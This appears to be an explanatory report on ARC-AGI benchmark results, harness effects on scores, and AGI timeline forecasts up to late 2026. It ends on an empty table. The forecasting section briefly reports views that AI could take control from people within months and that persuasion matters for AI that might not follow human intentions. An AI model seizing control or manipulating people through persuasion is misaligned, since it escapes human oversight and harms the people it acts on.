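*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the history of the benchmarks. The paper is from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run competitions on the benchmarks. The winner of the 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by searching through huge numbers of small programs built from hand-made parts. Over the next few years, developers made language models much larger, but this barely improved the models' scores on the puzzles.

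Two other methods did help. One was test-time training, in which a system trains briefly on a new puzzle's examples before it answers. The best competition entry of 2024 reached 53.5% this way. The other was reasoning in steps, which OpenAI's o1 and o3 models used in late 2024. Their improvement is evidence that reasoning in steps adds something that more text alone does not.

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles use the same kind of grid but require longer reasoning, such as applying several rules in sequence. More than 400 untrained people helped check that humans could solve every puzzle. They averaged about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. AI systems did very badly at first. According to eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*, Claude 3.7 scored 0.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.3%.

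By the end of 2025, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 a puzzle. A system from the company Poetiq, which used Gemini 3 Pro to repeatedly improve its answers, reached 54% at $30 a puzzle. In July 2026, about 16 months after ARC-AGI-2 was released, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, matching the previous top scores.

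The foundation thinks some of this progress came from training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles and solve them, check the solutions automatically, train the model on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. As evidence of training on similar puzzles, *ARC-AGI-3* describes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to colour 3 as green and colour 6 as magenta, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI.

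That shows the model was trained on a lot of ARC material, but not that the material included answers to the private puzzles. In Chollet's terms, the model still had much more experience than the few examples in each puzzle, so a high score is weaker evidence of efficient learning than it would have been in 2019.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Players have to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess its goal and plan how to reach it, so causal reasoning matters much more than in the earlier puzzles. Later levels combine mechanisms from earlier ones. The designers tried to avoid similarities to existing games, and made the private games harder than the public ones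 and different in kind from them.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Its claim that "humans can solve 100%" of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The score also depends on efficiency. For each completed level, it is:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

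The human figure is roughly the median for the testers who finished that level. A system that takes twice as many actions gets only 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In an invented five-level game, suppose an AI matches the human figure on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the next two and fails the last. Its score for the game is:

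(1×1 + 2×1 + 3×0.25 + 4×0.25 + 5×0) / 15 ≈ 32%

People also lose points for slow or unfinished games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in reporting a low human score, but the scoring rule makes the estimate plausible. Alberto writes in the newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%, probably confusing the ability to solve the games with solving them efficiently.

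When ARC-AGI-3 launched, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6. The human standard was then the second-best of ten players. The foundation later changed it to the median, and Opus 4.6 led the revised table of launch scores with 0.50%. Alberto gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2% in July 2026.

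### One model, two scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two official scores from the same day on the semi-private games, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls, among other things, what the model can see of its own past.

OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see a record of its moves and some short notes, but once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A person in the same position would have to work out the game again on every turn from a list of key presses. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped material with a summary, a step called compaction, Sol's score on the public games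 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

The standard harness in Astra's test lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. The table shows some of ARC Prize's results at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
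| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra did better with no extra reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. So in the standard harness it mostly lacked continuity, not time to think. Strangely, Astra also did better in the standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning. This may be because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness keeps, but ARC Prize doesn't say whether this happened.

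Astra's 62.7% is the fair figure to compare with Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%, because all three scores came from the official conditions. Astra's score measures how well it plays when it must decide in advance what it will need to remember. TNW criticises reports, including its own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because those scores came from different harnesses.

The 99.9% figure is better evidence of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so it makes sense to let the model remember its thinking too. With the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

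It matters whether a harness contains any knowledge of the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use but not harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark". The foundation's early tests support this distinction. With a harness that researchers had built around a few public games, Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0% to 97.1%, but its score on another game stayed at 0%. The Provider Adapter contains no game-specific strategies, so the 99.9% score is hard to attribute to its engineers.

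### How people and models work out a game

A high score doesn't show whether a model learns a game the way a person does. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) had 64 people talk aloud while playing the 25 public games, then compared the players' 144 successful runs with 250 published runs by language models.

People drew analogies with things outside the game in 26% of their runs, and the models did so in 22% of their successful runs. One person thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the *Mario* games, tried it and dropped the idea. One model compared a game to peg solitaire. In half their runs, people described how something worked in rough, qualitative terms, for example that an enemy follows the player. The models did this in 14% of their successful runs and often gave exact numbers instead, such as a list of coordinates for an enemy's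 route.

Models also corrected 451 of 593 mistaken beliefs about game mechanisms, a rate similar to people's 11 of 15. The human total is certainly incomplete, because people don't say everything they think. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the sorting, although Liu and colleagues checked samples by hand and found few errors.

This is fairly good evidence that the models form and test hypotheses, draw analogies and plan within the same game. It also suggests a limit to the test. A game that a model can compare to peg solitaire isn't completely unfamiliar, and a model's training text describes far more games than any person has played. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend games that contradict familiar expectations.

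*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that human-like efficiency doesn't show that a model and a person learned the same abstractions. A direct test would be to change a rule halfway through a game and check whether the model revises its beliefs or keeps playing the old way.

### Ten abilities and two zeros

Games cover a small part of what people can do. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the rest in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they take their list of ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used psychological account of human cognitive abilities. Each ability is worth 10 points, which they divide among narrower skills. A system needs all 100 points to qualify as AGI.

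| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

On-the-spot reasoning includes deduction, induction and theory of mind, so it covers much of what Selman thought machines lacked. GPT-4 scored 0 out of 10 on it, and GPT-5 scored 7. Both scored 0 on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them.

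The total can mislead, because a system could score 90%, which sounds close to AGI, with a zero for memory storage. Such a system would be unable to retain what it learned from one day to the next. The total also depends on the choice to weight all abilities equally, and someone who cared more about reasoning than hearing would get a different result. The profile stops at GPT-5, so it is little help in judging what Astra can see or work out. The zero for memory storage is more likely to still hold, because it reflects how developers build and deploy these models.

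### Learning after training

A large language model's weights normally stop changing when training ends. Anything it learns later has to be in the text or stored reasoning available to it. This can be enough for an hour of play, as Astra's results show, but in the standard harness the notes Astra carries forward last for only one game, and its score doesn't depend on improving from one game to the next. *PotARCin* (2026) makes the same point about the older puzzles: "skill acquisition" in ARC means finding a rule within one task, not continual learning, which would mean adding new skills over months without losing old ones.

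The jump from 62.7% to 99.9% shows how much a model depends on its record of the past and how well a good record can work. The evidence for longer periods is weaker, and the declining scores in *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* came from models from 2025 or earlier.

Engineers have tried several ways to provide a better memory:

- Compaction summarises old material, so it saves space but may lose a detail that turns out to matter.
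- A system called VISTA stores visual experience from a game and retrieves it when needed. Another, called Schema, turns what the model has learned into a program that predicts the game.
- In a harness called PRO-LONG, which lets a model run code, Astra wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and for patrols.
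- Test-time training changes the network's own settings. It is the closest of the four to learning as people do it, but competition entries used it for one puzzle at a time.

The first three leave the network unchanged and give it better notes. That may be enough for many purposes, since people rely on notes too. But a lawyer who has handled two hundred tenancy disputes reads a new lease differently because of them, without looking up what she learned from each one. It isn't clear that notes can do the same for a model. An employer could test this by giving a person and a model the same unfamiliar job for three months, with all the notes they wanted, and comparing how much their error rates fell between the first week and the last.

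### Data efficiency and reliability

Astra needed about half as many actions as the typical successful tester. That isn't enough to show excellent data efficiency, because the score leaves out the prior knowledge and experience Astra brought to the game, which Chollet's definition puts in the denominator. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the score also leaves out internal computation and counts only actions in the game.

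Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. The comparison is rough and won't last, because computing prices fall quickly, and it doesn't measure learning. The best evidence that models still learn inefficiently is how developers train them. The foundation argues that reasoning models do well where they have broad knowledge of a domain and an exact way to check answers, and that companies have to pay to build both for each new area. A person can take on a new task without either, as the cook does when planning a house move.

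Some researchers are trying to solve unfamiliar tasks with fewer resources. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network that searches for short rules to explain each grid puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition with 24%, it reached 31.53%. That supports the case for combining the two approaches when budgets are low, but large language models now score about 90% on the same benchmark. AlexNot's built-in pattern-matchers, which people wrote, are also a form of prior knowledge.

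The remaining gap is reliability, and its clearest sign is a sharp fall in performance when a task becomes slightly less familiar. The Decoder describes tests on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In a game with common mechanisms, Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was also much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, whose format was public before Anthropic developed Opus 5. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained on.

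Those results are for Opus 5, and Astra may be steadier. But TNW reports that Astra still had a hallucination rate of 51% on a knowledge benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, down from 92% for its predecessor. Hallucination means giving false information as if it were true. Astra did worse than its predecessor on several other tests, including one of reasoning over long documents. So a model can learn almost any small game and still be unreliable about facts, a combination that would be strange in a person.

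### Whether AGI has arrived

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AGI already exists. Their comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, defines general intelligence as competence across many domains, at a reasonable depth in each. They say it doesn't require a mind that works like ours, or perfection or mastery of every subject, which no person has. The researchers argue that we credit other people with general intelligence because of how they talk and solve problems, without inspecting their brains, and that language models qualify by the same standard.

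This is a strong argument against anyone who demands more of machines than of people, but it is weaker on learning. On this view, how much training a system needed is separate from whether it now has the ability. That is reasonable for an employer with a fixed list of tasks. But if the list will change next year, a worker who can learn the new tasks in a week is very different from one whose supplier has to retrain it, even if they perform equally well today.

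The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees. In the spring, when the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation argued in a paper that language models "remain bound to task-specific training", and that developers now train them on chains of reasoning for each kind of task instead of on the answers. Chollet said at the time that any rapid improvement on the test would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. That improvement came within six months, so by his standard the models had made real progress.

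ARC Prize calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization", but Knoop says that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize's reason is that the games, unlike the real world, are small and closed, with fixed rules and a definite way to win. It says it had already warned, when it launched the test, that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

The two sides would accept different proof. The San Diego group considers broad competence in conversation and problem-solving enough, and thinks models have already shown it. To change their minds, a critic would presumably have to show that models lose this competence in ordinary situations where a person would not. Hendrycks and colleagues would want full marks on all ten abilities, including the kind of memory on which GPT-5 scored zero.

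ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. No single benchmark could prove that a machine has this ability. The most convincing evidence would be that people had tried hard to find tasks that ordinary people learn easily and the machine does not, and had failed.

For its next benchmarks, ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI's ability to improve itself. These would be useful, but failing them wouldn't show that an AI is below the level of a typical adult, because most people have never made an important discovery or designed a better AI system.

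## Forecasts since 2023 and why they disagree

As of December 2026, the main estimates of when AI will reach or pass human level range from 2027 to 2050. Most forecasters have moved their dates earlier since 2023, some by more than a decade. They still disagree, partly because they are forecasting different things.

### Surveys and panels

AI Impacts repeated its survey of AI researchers in October 2023, about eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 2,778 researchers answered questions nearly identical to the earlier ones. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI (unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people) by 2047, assuming science continued without disruption. That date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

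AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, and the 50% date moved to 2042. The forecast wait has fallen from 45 years in the first survey to 38, then 24, then about 18. The 50% date for full automation of labour in the 2023 survey was 2116, 48 years earlier than the year before but still 69 years later than the date for HLMI. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that all these dates also depend on how analysts choose to fit and combine the answers.

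The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP, which includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute defines AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system that outperformed 90% of lawyers and accountants but only 80% of therapists wouldn't count.

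The 2050 date also has a condition that is easy to miss, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that AGI existed. Suppose Dora, an invented panellist, holds both of these median views. Her chance of AGI by 2050 is:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

So Dora thinks AGI probably won't have arrived by 2050, and her 50% date without the condition is later than the headline.

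On the forecasting site Metaculus, which anyone can join, the dates in July 2026 were much earlier. About 1,800 forecasters put "weakly general AI" in August 2028, and about 1,900 put the "first general AI system" in October 2032. To meet the second definition, a system must, among other things, assemble a complicated model car and pass a long conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. This definition includes physical skill, which the LEAP definition leaves out, but doesn't require the system to outperform professionals.

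In a survey for a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A respondent with that view could still have expected AGI soon, if they thought somebody would find a better approach the next year. The survey also predates most of the progress on unfamiliar games and difficult mathematics.

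### What individual forecasters expect

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has quickly brought forward his forecast for AGI. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, published by Tom's Guide, reports that in December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he suggested around 2030, and in October he told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said in that interview. In April he had still listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems.

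The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes the most detailed forecasts of an early arrival, which the press has often misreported. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research in 2027. But Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, explained at the time that 2027 was the single year Kokotajlo thought most likely. His median had already moved to 2028, and other members of the team had later medians.

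The mode and median of a forecast can differ. A forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 45% spread thinly over later decades. Her mode is 2027, the single most likely year, but her median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's old model did. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported this as a delay, with 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, and quoted Kokotajlo as saying his own prediction was now "around 2030". Longterm Wiki, a site that collects summaries about AI, records the group's complaint that several newspapers had compared its old modal dates with its new medians, which made a modest change look large.

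The group's dates then moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The largest change came in November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. A company with this AI would rather rely on it entirely for research than employ a team of the best human researchers without AI. The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

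In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this goes slightly too far, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take control from people within 6 to 12 months, which is a forecast about AI's behavior as well as its capabilities.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, told Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in July 2026 that his median date for "transformative AI" was 2038. By this he means AI that is capable of taking over the world and that makes science and technology advance at least twice as fast as before. He couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months, but thought it more likely to come after the US presidential administration then in office than during it.

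Other well-known researchers are more sceptical. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has put AGI about a decade away. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, said in September 2026 that large language models were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Gary Marcus called the *AI 2027* narrative "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent. Neither LeCun nor Marcus gave a date in these statements.

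The table gives the main estimates, with the year of a 50% chance where the forecaster named one.

| Forecaster | When | What has to exist | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2,778 researchers | October 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | Science continues undisrupted |
| AI Impacts, over 1,000 researchers | December 2024 | The same | 2042 | The same |
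| LEAP, experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| LEAP, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 | The same |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters | July 2026 | "First general AI system", including some physical skill | October 2032 | – |
| Ord | July 2026 | AI that could take over the world and doubles the pace of science | 2038 | – |
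| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | – |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can replace all human AI researchers | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | – |

### Extrapolating time horizons

Many of the early dates rely on measurements by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR has skilled people do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives AI models the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish in five minutes a task that takes a person two hours.

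Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts very different models on one scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks because no single test was easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One set has 66 small steps in software work that take people 1 to 30 seconds. Another has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

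Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most jobs. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this model, from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. But 80% horizons have also risen fast. The best had reached three hours by April 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

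If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows each year by a factor of:

2^(12/D)

METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year. After adding longer tasks in January 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. But several later estimates put the doubling time at about four months, or growth of about 8 times a year.

To get a date from a trend like this, a forecaster also has to choose a target. Suppose the best model's horizon is 16 hours, a month of full-time work is 160 hours, and a year is 2,000.

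| Target horizon | Doublings needed | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 months |
| One year of work | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |

Someone who picks the month and the fast trend expects AI to reach the target in about a year, while someone who picks the year and the slow trend expects it to take about four. A paper by more than 20 researchers, which Exame reported on in September 2026, cites tentative extrapolations that months-long research projects will be automated around mid-2028.

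The trend may also be faster than exponential. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months, and the horizon would then have no limit. This could happen if an AI that could plan a year's work could plan ten years' work in the same way. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say that disagreement about the trend's shape can lead to vastly different predictions. They add that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They therefore now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

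The trend could also slow. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates the recent growth at about 10 times a year and attributes much of it to rapidly rising spending on reinforcement learning. It predicts that the pace will fall in 2026 or 2027, once this spending already takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. It still presents the fast growth as a sign that AGI may be only about three years away.

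By spring 2026, METR's time-horizon measurements were reaching their limit. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and at least one model had already reached that level. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* argues that policymakers should watch the slope, so it doesn't matter much whether a model's true horizon is 12 or 16 hours. That is right about any one model, but nobody can tell whether the slope has changed in the past few months if METR can't place the newest models on the chart.

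A more basic problem is that the tasks leave out work whose results are hard to check. A person can often check software by running it, but nobody can check in the same way whether a manager handled a resentful employee well, so a long horizon on software tasks is weak evidence about that job. Second Thoughts concluded in 2025 that the study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. The trend has since sped up, which weakens the case against those forecasts more than the broader conclusion.

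### AI that speeds up AI research

Forecasts for 2027 depend heavily on feedback, in which AI helps researchers build better AI sooner, and the better AI speeds up their work further. This can lead to explosive progress. Suppose a goal is four steps away and each step used to take researchers a year. If AI has just doubled their pace, and each completed step raises it by another 50%, they will reach the goal in about 1.2 years, compared with two years if their pace only doubled.

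| Step | Pace | Years, if all steps are equally hard | Years, if each step takes twice the work of the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 6.75 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| Total | | 1.2 | 3.2 |

Whether progress explodes depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder. Each step takes less time than the last if all the steps are equally hard, but if the work doubles with each step, the steps take longer and longer even though the researchers keep getting faster.

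The best evidence so far on the first part comes from METR, which spent about 11 weeks inside Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and published its report on 5 November 2026. According to the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

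METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Taking the figures at face value, the pace due to AI is:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

Lifland and colleagues use the same figure. It is smaller than the twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic's employees reported in informal polls, but METR treated those polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up employees doesn't necessarily speed up the company by the same amount. An engineer who writes code in a tenth of the time may still have to wait for an available computer to run the experiment.

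The estimate has several weaknesses, most of which METR acknowledges. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the acceleration might be limited to "well-specified tasks", which a program can grade, and that METR's team disagreed about some of it. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look faster by comparison. Infobae reports that METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months but wasn't confident about this.

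Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much".

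The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts mainly because of this report. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 by November. Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

- Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
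- Extending the growth in the productivity gains that employees report gives mid-2028.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027.
- Keeping only those runs of the group's own model that match METR's 1.7 gives a median of February 2027.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods rely on information from the same company over roughly the same period. The last method is also the most fragile. If a model gave an event a very low probability and the event happened, the few runs that match it may be right about the future, or the whole model may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for an error in the model but couldn't reach a strong conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates became later.

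Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether AI progress was accelerating, because the clearest sign was a single model that might have had an unusually large amount of training. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz thinks the report should not have surprised anyone who had listened to Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, though this is a target rather than a forecast.

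Ord doubts that the feedback will lead to an explosion, though he considers one credible. He told Wiblin that much depends on whether AI advances by "hill climbing", in which researchers make small changes and keep the ones that help, or by rare ideas such as the neural network itself. Current models may be able to do the hill climbing, but he thinks they haven't yet shown that they can come up with such ideas. METR's figures can't settle whether an explosion will happen, because a company can double its pace for a year by hill climbing and then run out of small changes that help.

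### Why the dates disagree

The forecasts disagree partly because they use different thresholds. A Superhuman AI Researcher only has to outperform people in one occupation, so someone could expect it in 2027 and still agree with the LEAP experts that AI won't beat nearly all therapists, teachers and judges before 2050. Hassabis may mean something less demanding than either, but Tom's Guide doesn't report his definition, so his date is hard to compare with the others.

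Forecasters still disagree when their thresholds are similar. AI that can automate all white-collar work is close to what the LEAP panel was asked about. Lifland and colleagues give such AI a 35–65% chance before 2028, while Dora, with her median views, gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050. These probabilities are roughly the same, but the dates are 22 years apart, a gap that differences in definition don't explain.

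Forecasts differ partly because forecasters disagree about whether progress in one area carries over to others. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how many people in the industry had hoped that training models on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, would also make them better in messier areas. During 2025 it became apparent that this mostly wasn't happening, and forecasts got longer. Someone who thinks each area still needs its own expensive training should expect a long wait before AI can do the last few occupations, unless they also expect an automated researcher to find a better method.

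Forecasts also depend on whether their definitions include social and physical skills. The LEAP definition and the phrase "white-collar work" leave out most physical jobs. HLMI includes them, because machines have to do "every task", so AI Impacts' date should be later than LEAP's, but it is earlier. Either the two groups hold different views, or respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave little thought to physical jobs.

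Ord adds a delay that most forecasts ignore, the time an AI would need to gain experience on the job. He suggests that a brilliant new AI would resemble the best graduate in the world applying for a first job. It could be a great junior journalist but wouldn't have lived through a scandal over a story, and it couldn't run Apple without learning the company's culture and earning people's trust. He guesses that it might take anywhere from six months to 20 years to reach a senior level, depending on the job. Many copies could shorten the delay by pooling their experience, but they can't experience events that haven't happened yet. If Ord is right, an AI could meet a test of intelligence years before it met LEAP's standard.

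None of these headline forecasts is about social understanding itself. LEAP includes it indirectly, since a good therapist or sales manager needs it, and a hostile judge in the Metaculus conversation could test for it. The Superhuman AI Researcher hardly needs it. In NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, says superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. He names a related skill, persuasion, as one of the particularly important ones for an AI that might not follow human intentions, but success at persuasion is only weak evidence of social understanding.

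Existing surveys can't be used to estimate when AI will have theory of mind, because forecasters haven't answered a direct question about it. Researchers could easily write one, for example by asking when an AI that has worked with ten strangers for three months will predict their reactions to bad news as well as a new human colleague does.

Governments and companies could also change the dates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down. Lifland and colleagues want a pause, so their 2027 forecast is partly a warning about what happens without one. If development slows and the Superhuman AI Researcher doesn't arrive until 2031, that won't prove the forecast wrong, because the forecast was for development without a slowdown.

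Finally, many forecasters have something to gain. Anthropic was about to go public when METR published its report, and an early date for AGI makes an AI company sound valuable. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the technology seriously. People who campaign for a pause also have a reason to prefer early dates, while a well-known sceptic would be embarrassed if AGI arrived early. We can infer from these interests which way each forecaster might lean, but not by how much, so it is better to look at how their predictions have turned out.

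### How recent forecasts have scored

None of the AGI forecasts in the table can be scored yet, but forecasters have also made many smaller predictions. In most of the recent ones that Todd reviewed in October 2026, they underestimated how fast AI would progress. He is a member of the LEAP panel and included his own mistakes.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
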